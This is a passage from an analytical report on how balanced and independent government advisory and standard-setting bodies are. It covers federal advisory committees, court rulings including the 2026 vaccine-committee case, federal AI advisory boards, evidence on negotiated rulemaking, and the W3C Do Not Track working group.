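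The database contained usable scores for 1,081 of the 2,500. An algorithm places donors on a line so that people who give to the same candidates are close together. Most scores fall between −2 (most liberal) and +2 (most conservative), and the average donor is at zero. The scores predict fairly well how donors answer survey questions on topics like abortion, immigration and the environment.

The committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right during most of the period of Republican control. The most common position among members flipped soon after George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton, and again after Barack Obama replaced Bush. A change of president about as large as going from Obama to Bush was associated with new appointees who were 0.611 points more conservative. That is close to the 0.626-point gap between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and Debbie Wasserman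 Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. Members' scores did not track the views of the sitting Congress or of the Congress that created the committee.

#### What donations can't show

The sampled members without a score, 57% of the total, may be less partisan than the donors. If their views didn't change from one president to the next, the average shift across all appointees would be about 0.26 points instead of 0.61. Feinstein and Hemel suspect, however, that many of them have political motives too.

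The sample also contains fewer than one scored member for every two committees, so it can't show whether any particular committee was balanced. A rightward shift in the total could mean that every committee moved a little or that a few changed completely. A check of the members of nine committees on the environment, finance and tax gave results consistent with the larger sample.

A bigger problem for standards is that party preference is a poor guide to economic interest. A vendor's engineer and an academic who thinks the vendor's test is useless may well donate to the same candidates. A committee could be evenly split between Democrats and Republicans and still consist entirely of people who work for vendors. The study is therefore weak evidence about capture by industry, though it is good evidence that committees end up full of the president's political allies, whether because officials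 choose them or because opponents decline to serve.

#### Why an agency head wants a committee

Feinstein and Hemel also examined when agencies use committees that advise on policy. They combined records from 16 departments and agencies with a survey that measured how liberal or conservative senior career officials were. Agencies created and convened more committees when the president's politics differed from those of the permanent staff. Democratic administrations used them more at the Pentagon, where the staff are relatively conservative, and Republican administrations used them more at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where the staff are the most liberal.

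The proposed explanation is that political appointees need technical knowledge but don't trust the staff who have it, so they look for friendlier experts outside. The evidence is correlational, and the survey dates from 2007 and 2008, so it can't capture changes in the staff's views over the 21 years. In the case studies, appointees used committees to overcome staff opposition on women in the military under Clinton and on childhood lead poisoning under Bush. Under Obama, immigration officials defeated a committee's attempt to reform family detention.

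If this is right, a one-sided committee may still give an agency head a second opinion, because the staff lean one way and the committee the other. The agency as a whole then has some balance even if the committee has none. A one-sided committee that writes a standard doesn't provide this balance unless someone with different views reviews its work.

Advisory committees don't always reach the conclusions that the officials who appoint them want. In 2001, President George W. Bush's first EPA administrator asked a committee to re-examine arsenic in drinking water. The committee confirmed the career staff's findings, and the EPA cut the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10.

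### Why courts seldom enforce the duty

People who think a committee is unbalanced can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. But that law does not let courts review decisions "committed to agency discretion", such as those made under a statute so vague that a judge has no standard to apply.

Public health groups met this exclusion when they challenged six committees that advise American trade negotiators on subjects such as consumer goods, finance and technical standards. None had a member from public health, the groups complained, and the US Trade Representative hadn't replied to their request to appoint one to each. In *Cpath v. Office of US Trade*, Smith (2008) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that judges couldn't review the complaint. The Act didn't specify whose views had to be present.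 The trade statute did call for members from industry, labour, agriculture and services "insofar as is practicable", but it gave judges no standard for deciding when including a particular interest was practicable. The court therefore had no reasoned way to decide whether adding one public health member would produce the right balance.

The opinion adopted Judge Laurence Silberman's 1989 argument that the relevant points of view are "virtually infinite", so choosing among them is a political decision. The argument has some merit. A committee on trade in medicines could include drug companies, generic manufacturers, doctors, insurers, and patients in America and abroad, and each group could split further.

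The Ninth Circuit called its holding narrow, and other appeals courts have been willing to review balance. The Tenth Circuit did so in 2004 for councils that advise on public land, where regulations gave express guidance on who should sit on them. This is a practical argument for numerical limits such as a one-third rule, which may be crude but which a judge can check by counting members.

Challengers who persuade a court to consider a committee's balance may still lose. When an anti-hunger coalition challenged a committee that President Reagan had created to find savings in federal programmes, the courts accepted in 1983 that they could consider its balance. They found nothing wrong, because Reagan had wanted the expertise of private-sector managers and the committee supplied it. The word "functions" in the Act therefore allows an agency to define a committee's job narrowly and choose only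 the sort of people who do that job.

#### Reviewing the discussion instead of the seats

Walters (2012), in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, complains that the Act's main protection against capture goes largely unused because judges either refuse to apply it or defer heavily to the agency. Walters proposes that judges ask whether the committee's record includes all the relevant viewpoints, instead of trying to weigh interests against each other. Courts already do something similar when they check whether an agency has considered the important aspects of a problem.

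In the trade case, a judge would have looked for evidence that the committees had discussed how trade agreements affect public health. If the minutes contained nothing on the subject, the groups would have had a strong case even without a right to a seat.

This would catch the worst omissions, but Silberman's objection still partly applies, because somebody has to decide which viewpoints are relevant. A committee could also learn to mention an objection, dismiss it in a paragraph and vote as it had always intended. ANSI's duty to answer objections in writing has the same weakness. An opponent who sits on the committee can keep asking questions after the written answer is given.

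### The EPA's bar on grant holders

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He argued that advisers funded by the agency can't be independent of it, and said that members of its main science committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years.

The concern is reasonable, since a scientist might hesitate to criticise the agency that funds their laboratory. But the EPA awards grants for research on pollution and health, so the bar most affected academics who study the questions on which the agency needs advice. It exempted state, local and tribal governments and did not cover industry funding, so a university toxicologist had to choose between an EPA grant and a committee seat, while one employed by a chemical company could join without giving anything up.

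Three courts ruled against the EPA in early 2020. In a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, held that judges could review whether the EPA's bar on grant holders broke the Act's balance requirement, but didn't decide whether it did. A federal judge in New York found that the EPA had failed to explain why it stopped letting grant holders serve, and struck the bar down in April. Later that month, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., also faulted the lack of explanation. The EPA chose not to appeal the New York ruling.

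The EPA episode shows how a rule about independence can deprive a committee of expertise, particularly when one funder pays for much of the research in a field. It doesn't prove that grant holders gave unbiased advice, or that the committees gave worse advice without them. A balance requirement needn't exclude experts. The EPA could have kept the grant holders and added qualified people who didn't depend on its money, although it would have had to find them.

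In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of the agency's two most prominent science committees and restarted the selection process. He said this would restore scientific integrity, but the committees' membership changed with the party in power, as the donation data would predict.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Once the CDC's director adopts a recommendation, insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient, and several public health programmes must provide it. The committee is formally advisory, but its recommendations can have legal effects much like those of a private standard that a government adopts.

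Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices on June 9, 2025 and announced the first replacements two days later. He also called outside medical organisations "special interest groups" and removed their representatives from the committee's workgroups, which study the research and draft the wording for its votes. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups were already suing over vaccine policy and added a challenge to the new membership in November.

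Judge Murphy ruled in March that the new committee probably violated the Act (*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Kennedy had replaced the members without the rigorous screening that the committee had used for decades. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the judge went through the appointees' qualifications one by one. The order blocked 13 of them from serving and suspended three of the new committee's votes. One of these votes, which weakened the recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B, had passed eight to three, so the new members didn't all think alike. The government maintained that the committee was fairly balanced.

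Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) explains that the medical groups had a right to sue because Kennedy had excluded them from the workgroups. They also had advantages that the trade plaintiffs had lacked. They sued in Massachusetts, where the First Circuit's 2020 decision on the EPA binds federal judges. The vaccine committee also had a charter, a balance plan and written procedures, which gave the judge more to rely on than the text of the Act.

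The emphasis on qualifications probably helped too, because it is easier for a judge to assess whether vaccine advisers know about vaccines than to decide which opinions about vaccines should be represented. The committee's function excused a one-sided membership in the Reagan case, but here it counted against the government, because a committee that evaluates vaccines needs members who can do so.

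#### When advice becomes binding

Before ruling, the judge asked both sides in *Scheduling Order* (Murphy, 2026) whether the Act covered the vaccine committee. In 2025 the Supreme Court had remarked that another health panel stopped being an advisory committee in 2010, when Congress gave it power to issue binding recommendations. The plaintiffs replied that the vaccine committee was still mainly advisory, since its recommendations take effect only when the CDC director adopts them. Both sides agreed that the Act applied.

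The Supreme Court's remark implies that a committee could lose its duty of balance under the Act when its decisions become binding, which is when balance matters most. If Congress gave a federal committee the power to write binding AI standards, it would be wise to put a balance requirement in the same statute.

An agency can also bypass its advisory committee. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without involving the committee. Murphy suspended that change as well, because several statutes mention the committee's recommendations. A committee without such a statutory role could have no influence even if its membership were perfectly balanced.

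#### The appeal and the empty committee

The government appealed only the order blocking the 13 members. The First Circuit heard the case on October 6, 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the court's chief judge, David Barron, complained at the hearing that the order didn't explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. The government could therefore win on the choice of remedy without the appeals court deciding that the committee was balanced.

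For now, the case shows that a court can enforce fair balance against a cabinet secretary, at least provisionally and in one part of the country. It doesn't overturn the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Committees with vaguer functions and less detailed procedures would be harder to defend.

Enforcement has also led to deadlock. The committee cancelled two meetings between the March order and the October hearing. The government argues that it can't rebuild the membership because the court might block new appointees too. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the appeals court that the order protects public health. In *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026), published by one of the plaintiffs, former CDC director Rochelle Walensky lists pending decisions, including whether to recommend an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. The health department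 issued a new charter in June that narrows the committee's role, and the department is taking nominations for members until December 31.

Because the judge suspended the new votes and the shorter childhood schedule, the country has mostly fallen back on older recommendations. That is probably tolerable for a while with vaccines doctors have used for decades. It would work less well for AI standards, because an older standard may not exist or may describe systems nobody uses any more.

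### Federal AI committees

Members of AI advisory committees have proved just as easy to dismiss. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board, which included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, along with academics and civil rights advocates. On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the department's acting head ended all memberships on its advisory committees, including those of the board's members, who had been appointed less than nine months earlier.

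Three days later Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as one of its two chairs. The order allowed up to 24 members but did not specify what share of them should come from industry, universities or the public.

Congress had tried to be more specific when it created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, under a law that took effect in January 2021. The law calls for members from universities, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories. It doesn't set how many should come from each, and it leaves the choice to the commerce secretary.

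## Negotiated rulemaking, where every interest must agree

Most federal advisory committees comment on a decision that an official will make, but a negotiated rulemaking committee writes the first draft of the regulation. Any one of its members can normally block an agreement, so the procedure is a test of what happens when each affected interest has a veto as well as a seat.

Under the ordinary procedure, an agency drafts a regulation, publishes it, considers public comments and issues a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, notes that as early as the 1960s many agencies found this process increasingly adversarial. *Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) traces negotiated rulemaking to a 1979 essay by Schuck, a law professor. Philip Harter, an expert on administrative law,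 turned the idea into a workable procedure in a 1982 report for ACUS. He argued that a rule supported by the affected interests would have a political legitimacy that other rules lack.

The Federal Aviation Administration tried the procedure first, in 1983, for a rule on how long airline pilots may fly and how much they must rest. Congress endorsed it in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 and made the Act permanent in 1996.

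### From convener to final rule

Suppose a federal agency wanted to regulate bias tests for hiring software. It could first hire a convener to find out which interests the rule would affect and whether a committee was worth trying. To go ahead, the agency head would then have to determine that negotiation was in the public interest. The Act requires the agency head to consider, among other things, whether the rule affects a limited number of identifiable interests, whether a balanced committee could represent them, and whether that committee is reasonably likely to agree within a fixed time.

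The agency would next publish a list of the interests and the people it proposed to represent them. Anyone who felt left out would have at least 30 days to comment or apply for a seat. The Act limits a committee to 25 members, unless the agency head decides that it needs more to function or to achieve balance. At least one member must come from the agency and has the same rights as the others. The committee can approve an impartial facilitator to run its meetings.

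Consensus has a stricter meaning here than at ANSI. The Act defines it as unanimous agreement, or any lesser level of agreement that the committee unanimously accepts. A committee of vendors, employers and job applicants, for example, could adopt a two-thirds rule only if the applicants' representative agreed to give up the veto.

If the committee agreed on a text, the agency would normally publish it as its proposed rule and take public comments. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) points out that the agreement binds nobody, so the agency can change or drop the text, and members can oppose a rule they helped write. Courts review the final rule as strictly as any other.

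The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally applies to these committees and requires their membership to be fairly balanced. But the 1990 Act bars lawsuits over an agency's choice of members, so a group that doesn't get a seat has to wait and challenge the final rule.

### What a veto is worth

On a committee that needs a two-thirds majority, the applicants' influence depends on how many seats they have. Under unanimity, a single representative of the applicants can block a draft as effectively as ten vendors can. This seems to solve the problem of being outnumbered, although somebody still has to pay the representative to attend.

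Each member's veto has limited power because the agency can write the rule itself if the talks fail. Members therefore have to compare the draft with what the agency would otherwise do, and a veto is most useful to the side whose position the agency already favours. Suppose vendors want a bias test with 200 applications per group and applicants want 1,800. If the agency would require 1,800 anyway, the applicants have no reason to accept a compromise of 1,000. The same is true of the vendors if the agency would require 200.

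Harter saw the importance of this fallback. The tribute *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2024) describes a design in which the agency's negotiator could tell the others what the agency would probably do if they failed to agree. A private standards committee usually has no such fallback, so a deadlock can suit a member who would prefer no standard.

A dispute over haze at the Grand Canyon shows how bargaining can improve on an agency's plan. In 1991 the EPA proposed that a coal-fired power plant cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over 30 days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted a 90% cut, averaged over three hours. After two months of talks, the groups and the plant's owners agreed to a 90% cut averaged over a full year, which made it much easier for the owners to offset days of high emissions.

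The EPA ran these talks outside the 1990 Act, but people cited them as a model for it. Their admirers left out a lawsuit that Coglianese (1997) reports in *Assessing Consensus*. The negotiators had found a bargain that suited every participant, but five irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity had not taken part. The districts sued because they expected the bargain to raise their energy costs, and they lost.

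### Thirty-five rules in thirteen years

Supporters promised Congress that negotiation would produce rules faster and keep them out of court. To test both promises, Coglianese searched official notices for every negotiated rulemaking that a federal agency had announced by the end of 1996, and found 67. Agencies had abandoned 13, were still working on 19, and had issued final rules from 35. Those rules made up less than a tenth of one percent of all final rules that agencies issued over the same years.

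The 35 rules took an average of 835 days from the announcement of the negotiation to the final rule. The quickest, on operating drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days. The slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took 2,528 days, or nearly seven years, and its committee never reached full consensus because one party walked out.

These durations mean little without a comparison. An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong compared four negotiated EPA rules with about 150 of the agency's more substantial rules. The negotiated rules averaged 778 days and the whole group averaged 1,108, which suggested a saving of 11 months. Vice President Gore's review of government performance repeated the claim. But the medians were almost identical, at 868 and 872 days, and the EPA had completed only a few negotiated rules by then. Coglianese examined all 12 that it had finished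 by the end of 1996.

| | EPA's negotiated rules | EPA's rules in general |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to final rule | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time to final rule | 777 days | 872 days |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of all rules, 35% of significant rules under two statutes |
| Share of major rules challenged in court | 75% (3 of 4) | 57% under the same two statutes |

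The apparent saving of about three months is probably an artefact of different starting dates. Kerwin and Furlong counted from when a rule entered the EPA's internal tracking system, whereas Coglianese counted from the public announcement, after much of the preparation. For the four rules in both studies, this difference came to 131 days. Adding 131 days to the average for all 12 negotiated rules makes them slightly slower than the comparison group.

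Elapsed time also doesn't measure how much work people did. An ordinary rule can sit untouched for months while staff work on other things, but a negotiation requires many people to attend meetings. An early EPA report found that the agency's negotiators spent far more time on negotiated rules than managers usually spend on one rule. The Congressional Research Service also cites a 1999 study that found negotiation had no discernible effect on the time between a proposed rule and a final one.

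### Half of the EPA's negotiated rules went to court

Much of the enthusiasm for negotiation rested on a wrong statistic. For years, members of Congress, officials and scholars repeated that opponents challenged 80% of the EPA's rules in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency. EPA staff from that period confirmed that it was a rough estimate without systematic analysis. Between 1987 and 1991, the EPA issued 1,568 rules and faced 411 cases in the appeals courts, a rate of 26%.

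Many of those rules were too routine for anyone to consider negotiating. Coglianese therefore also examined 220 significant rules under the main federal laws on air pollution and hazardous waste. Opponents challenged 77 of them, or 35%. That rate is a fairer comparison for the six challenges to the EPA's 12 negotiated rules.

With only 12 rules, the figures don't establish that negotiation provokes lawsuits. If negotiation made no difference and each rule independently had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more would still end up in court about 21% of the time. The figures are much harder to reconcile with the benefit that supporters of negotiation promised. If it had halved the risk, the chance of six or more challenges would be only about 1%.

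#### Who sued, and why

In five of the six cases, the challengers included committee members or interests represented on the committee. Some objected to parts of a rule that the committee had not discussed, and others thought the agency had departed from the agreement. The American Water Works Association, which had helped negotiate a rule on collecting data about drinking water, sued over a monitoring procedure that it said first appeared in the final version. It dropped the case after further talks with the EPA.

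The dispute over cleaner gasoline was the most embarrassing because the press had described the agreement as almost impossible to challenge. The committee included environmental groups and the car, oil and renewable fuel industries. Within ten days of the final rule's publication, Texaco and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, sued to stop the EPA from publishing data that refiners considered confidential. An association of about 200 tank truck companies, which had no seat on the committee, objected that its members would be liable for faulty fuel they had only carried. Venezuela and Brazil, also without seats, persuaded the World Trade Organization that the rule discriminated against foreign refiners.

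Drivers then complained of headaches and dizziness from MTBE, the additive that refiners used to comply, and the chemical later turned up in groundwater. Congress had required oxygenated fuel, so the committee doesn't deserve all the blame. But getting every interest to agree didn't ensure that the rule was sound.

Coglianese argues that negotiation creates new disputes. Groups can fight over who gets a seat, and members can disagree about what the agreement means, especially on points it doesn't cover. A member who made concessions to get a clause may also resent losing it more than a member of the public would resent having a comment ignored.

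### Harter's objections

Harter called these findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed" and published a reply in 1997. Coglianese answered a later round of criticism in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001).

Coglianese counted the time taken by negotiated rules only from the announcement of the negotiation. Harter's objection that official notices make negotiation look slow, because agencies sometimes propose a rule long before they decide to negotiate it, therefore fails. Coglianese's method favours negotiation because it leaves out the preparatory work.

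Harter had a better argument about a rule on chemical leaks from industrial equipment. It took 1,823 days, largely because Congress amended the Clean Air Act after the talks and the EPA folded the agreement into a much bigger rule. Harter was right that the committee caused neither delay, though Coglianese replies that new laws delay ordinary rules too. Leaving the rule out barely changes the result. The other 11 rules average about 940 days, and with the 131 days for the late start added back, negotiation saves about five weeks.

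The way agencies choose rules for negotiation could also bias the results. If an agency negotiates only when it expects a fight, the procedure will look worse than it is. Coglianese thinks the bias goes the other way, because the Act steers agencies towards rules with few parties and good prospects of agreement. The EPA described the rules it negotiated as "second-tier". Four of the 12 were major rules, which mostly means very expensive ones, and that share is close to the 29% in Kerwin and Furlong's group of significant rules. The EPA is therefore unlikely to have picked unusually important rules, but a cheap rule can still be bitterly contested. Coglianese is probably right, but agencies did not choose the rules at random, so bias in either direction remains possible.

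Outsiders had sued over rules that the negotiators accepted, although Harter told Congress in 1996 that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule "issued by the agency intact". Harter also argued that Coglianese had failed to appreciate differences between lawsuits. Some suits are minor, and most of the objections to the chemical leaks rule concerned parts that nobody had negotiated. But even if that rule is not counted as challenged, five of the 12 rules were, or 42%. The suits don't look unusually mild either. Judges decided two of the six, or 33%, compared with 29% of all challenges to EPA rules filed between 1979 and 1990 in the main appeals court for such cases.

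Harter's last argument was that quality matters more than speed or lawsuits, and that negotiated rules are better. Coglianese answers that Harter offered no credible evidence of this. The best available evidence is what participants told interviewers.

### What the participants thought

Kerwin and Laura Langbein, a professor of public affairs, interviewed 101 people who had taken part in eight EPA negotiations. They later interviewed about 50 participants in six ordinary EPA rulemakings for comparison. In *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Freeman and Langbein (2000) used the results to defend negotiated rulemaking. The EPA supported their research.

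Participants in the negotiations reported learning more than the comparison group. They were happier with the quality of the information and the final rule, and more satisfied overall. Freeman and Langbein conclude that meeting face to face built trust. Two-thirds of the negotiators thought they had substantially affected the outcome, but 95% named something they disliked about the process.

Some of this satisfaction came from getting a good result. On an 11-point scale, participants rated the process 0.3 points higher for each extra point they gave to the rule's overall efficiency and its net benefit for their own organisation. But the negotiators remained more satisfied after the researchers allowed for these two ratings, so a good result doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

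Among negotiators, 85% said the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, as did 76% of the comparison group. Kerwin and Langbein reported in a preliminary draft, cited by Coglianese, that this small gap was not statistically significant. People could apparently like the process more without getting clearly better value from it, perhaps because it took so much of their time.

The sample probably makes negotiation look more successful than it is. Only one of the eight talks had failed to reach consensus, and six of the 101 interviews came from it. Kerwin and Langbein also had to leave out the contentious farmworker rule because they had trouble finding the participants. Because people in the same talks shared an experience, 101 interviews about eight rules also provide much less information than interviews about 101 separate rules.

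Freeman and Langbein consider whether people praised the process because they had put so much work into it, and reply that acceptance is valuable whatever causes it. That is a reasonable answer about whether members accept their own rule, but it doesn't help show that the rule is technically good. Freeman and Langbein acknowledge that Kerwin and Langbein did not measure quality independently.

#### Did powerful interests gain more?

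Critics had predicted that companies with more money and expertise would dominate the talks. Participants reported that some parties had too much influence about as often in negotiations as in ordinary rulemakings. In both settings, they most often named the EPA and big business. They named environmental groups slightly more often in negotiations.

Smaller and poorer groups still bore a disproportionate share of the costs and found it harder to decide whether to join. According to Coglianese, representatives of environmental groups were also significantly less satisfied than other negotiators. Freeman and Langbein found no sign that the shortage of resources led to worse outcomes for these groups, and concluded that negotiation allows no more capture than the usual process.

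That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The interviews recorded who seemed influential, and a skilful lobbyist may not seem so. To detect capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, a researcher would have to compare successive drafts with an independent account of the public interest. The interviews do count against the simpler claim that taking part in the negotiation gives industry a visible extra advantage. They can't show whether a group too poor to attend would have changed the result.

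#### People outside the room

Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as the acceptability of a regulation to those who helped develop it. Under that definition, the interviews are good evidence of a benefit, but they provide almost no evidence about people who did not take part. The tank truck companies and the irrigation districts, which were not interviewed, would presumably have given different answers.

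In Kerwin and Langbein's interviews with committee participants, 35% said that at least one affected interest had no representative on the committee, and 12% said they had to press the EPA to let them in. These figures probably understate how many groups wanted a seat, because every respondent had got one.

Freeman and Langbein argue that a satisfied committee can still serve the wider public, and the interviews don't contradict this. But vendors, employers and even a representative of job applicants could all like a bias test that older applicants thought useless. Finding out what applicants think would require surveying them, preferably after telling some of them how the committee had worked.

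### Oil spills, asbestos and a beach

Three negotiations with different endings show how much depends on what happens around the committee.

The Coast Guard negotiated a rule on how ships must plan for oil spills, and its committee reached full consensus. The rule was one of only five among Coglianese's 35 rules with estimated costs above $100 million a year, so unanimity is possible even when a lot of money is at stake. But the final rule did not come out until January 1996, more than four years after the Coast Guard announced the talks.

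The EPA's rule on asbestos in schools took 290 days, the shortest time for any of the agency's 12 negotiated rules. The talks paused so that more groups could seek seats, and they ended in a limited consensus, which left the EPA to settle the rest. The Safe Buildings Alliance, a trade association for the asbestos industry, signed the agreement and then sued. It complained that the EPA hadn't defined a safe level of exposure, and argued that removing asbestos would put more fibres into the air. The court upheld the rule.

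The National Park Service tried to negotiate a rule on where people could drive at Cape Hatteras, a national seashore in North Carolina where birds and turtles nest on the beaches. Its committee met from January 2008 to February 2009 and failed to agree. Before the first meeting, environmental groups had sued over the lack of a driving plan. In April 2008, during the talks, a court-approved settlement restricted driving until the Park Service had a permanent rule. Environmental groups would now keep those protections even if the committee failed. The Park Service wrote the rule itself and issued it in 2012, and supporters of beach driving sued.

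### Student loans in 2025 and 2026

Since 1998, federal law has required the Department of Education to negotiate its rules on student aid unless the education secretary finds that this would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. The department therefore can't reserve negotiation for easy subjects, so its record suffers less from the selection problem than the EPA's does.

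The department told ACUS that its early negotiations had saved no significant time. Trade schools and loan companies also challenged several of its rules in court. In one case, companies that service student loans accused the department of breaking promises it had made during the talks.

In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Education convened a committee on Public Service Loan Forgiveness, which cancels the remaining federal student debt of people who have worked for ten years in government or for qualifying nonprofits. The department wanted to exclude employers it judged to have a substantial illegal purpose. The members, who represented borrowers, colleges and states among others, did not reach consensus, so the department was free to write the rule alone. It issued the final rule in October, and states, cities and unions sued within days.

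A committee on borrowing limits did reach consensus in November 2025. Congress had capped federal loans at $200,000 for students in professional degrees and $100,000 for other graduate students, but the department had to decide which degrees counted as professional. The committee's definition included medicine and law but left out nursing. Its seats had gone to broad groups such as colleges, students and borrowers, not to individual professions. Nursing organisations protested as soon as they saw the result. The department used this definition in the rule it proposed in January 2026.

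## The Do Not Track working group

In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation that publishes web standards, began trying to standardise Do Not Track, a browser signal for asking websites not to track the user. Unlike an agency whose negotiated rulemaking committee has failed, the W3C had no power to write the rule itself. When the work ended in January 2019, the W3C had finished two documents, but too few companies were willing to follow them.

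Many web pages load advertisements from companies the reader never chose to deal with. Such a company can store a cookie, a small file containing a unique number, in the reader's browser and look for it on every other site that carries its advertisements, gradually learning what the person reads and buys. In 2007 American consumer groups proposed a national opt-out list like the one that stops telephone sales calls. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission called for an industry-led version in 2010, browser makers began building one, and Microsoft asked W3C to standardise a Do Not Track signal.

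### A broad group without a quota

W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* required the group to seek out people with consumer privacy, advertising and regulatory perspectives, but no interest had a fixed share of seats or votes. The case is therefore evidence of what happens when opposed interests work together, but not of whether a numerical rule such as ANSI's one-third limit would have helped.

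In March 2014 the working group had 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts who paid no fee, according to *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014), which drew on interviews with participants. Over the years the group included advertising associations, the main browser makers, digital rights organisations, academics from Stanford and Princeton, and a representative of Europe's data protection regulators.

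Taking part required a lot of money and time. The fee was more than $68,000 for a large company and $7,900 for a large non-profit. Under the charter, each participant was also expected to give one working day a week, or nearly 130 days between the first meeting in September 2011 and March 2014. Companies paid lawyers and lobbyists to participate, while many privacy advocates volunteered. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade associations, attended alongside its own member associations and several of their member companies. Some industry participants complained that large multinationals dominated the group to the disadvantage of smaller firms.

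W3C groups decide by consensus, but a chair who has considered the objections can record a decision and move on. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and privacy advocate, recalled that the chairs at first wanted agreement from three camps: companies that track users, browser makers, and user advocates. That would have given each camp an informal veto. Mayer complained that the rule changed depending on when and whom you asked.

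### The signal and its meaning

The group worked on two documents, one of which defined the signal's format. A browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to its request for a page if the user prefers not to be tracked, "DNT: 0" if the user allows tracking, and nothing if the user has expressed no preference. The other document, on compliance, had to define tracking and specify what a company must stop doing when it receives "DNT: 1".

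For the signal's format, browsers and websites mostly just need to make the same choice. If browsers send a 1 and websites expect the word "yes", the signal fails, but nobody loses much whichever version the group picks. Defining tracking, however, requires a choice between values, because a broad definition would cost advertising companies money and a narrow one would leave users less protected. Even perfect technical knowledge wouldn't settle that choice.

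The signal also couldn't block anything. *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards* (Doty, 2020), a dissertation by an editor of the compliance document, describes it as "expressive rather than self-enforcing", meaning it works only if the companies receiving it cooperate.

W3C tried to keep the documents together through the charter, which let the format document reach the last stage before final approval only if there was consensus on compliance. But the engineers found a way to finish the format without defining compliance. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) lets a website reply with a link to whichever set of compliance rules it claims to follow. Two websites could therefore both claim to honour the signal while treating the same user quite differently.

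### The dispute over defaults

At a White House event in February 2012, the advertising alliance promised to start work on honouring browser signals under its own opt-out programme, and expected to finish within nine months. On May 31 Microsoft announced that it would switch on Do Not Track by default in Internet Explorer. In June the working group reached consensus that browsers should not do so. The final format document requires an ordinary browser to send no signal until the user makes a choice, although a browser installed specifically for privacy may send one from the start.

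The default mattered because it determined how many people would send the signal. Fewer than 2 million people had used the alliance's own opt-out by April 2013, in a country of more than 300 million. In July, Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, one of the alliance's member associations, told the group that 20 to 25% of users were already sending the signal and that he expected 50% soon. He said that treating it as an opt-out was "no longer tenable".

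Suppose an advertising company earns $100 million a year and would lose half its revenue from every user it can't target. Honouring the signal costs it $500,000 a year if 1% of users send it, $12.5 million at 25%, and $25 million at 50%. A promise made in February 2012 could therefore cost the company far more 18 months later if many more users were sending the signal.

Zaneis's forecast was disputed. Alex Fowler of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked for published evidence of the higher figures, and the group never agreed on the facts. But the advertisers had a reasonable complaint. Antivirus programs and Wi-Fi routers could add the signal without asking anyone, so a company receiving it couldn't tell whether the user had chosen it.

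### Two drafts in the summer of 2013

Peter Swire, a law professor who had become co-chair in November 2012, circulated a compliance draft on June 10, 2013. It defined tracking as keeping or using data after a page had loaded, if the data could be associated with a particular user or device, and it listed permitted uses, such as security. The advertising alliance and its supporters submitted a rival text later that month. Their definition covered only records that linked a person or device to the sites or addresses visited across unaffiliated websites.

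If someone switched on Do Not Track, read several car reviews and ordered flowers, the June draft would have barred an advertising company from keeping a record of this to target the person later. Under the alliance's text, the company could convert the visits into scores for interest in cars and flowers, delete the addresses, attach the scores to the person's cookie and go on showing car advertisements. Shane Wiley of Yahoo, who defended the alliance's text in dozens of emails, gave much the same example.

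Industry members were on both sides. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla preferred the June draft, and an association of online publishers objected that consumers who turned on Do Not Track would not expect targeted advertising to continue.

The co-chairs asked for written objections to both texts and received 27 comments. They then chose between the texts by weighing the arguments instead of counting votes (Schunter and Swire, 2013, *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision*). They used five criteria that Swire had proposed in February. Two of these were in tension, because the standard had to change existing practice significantly and companies had to adopt it. The alliance's supporters argued that industry would adopt their text and ignore the other. The chairs replied that under the alliance's text the signal would not stop targeting or data collection, and on July 15 they chose the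 June draft.

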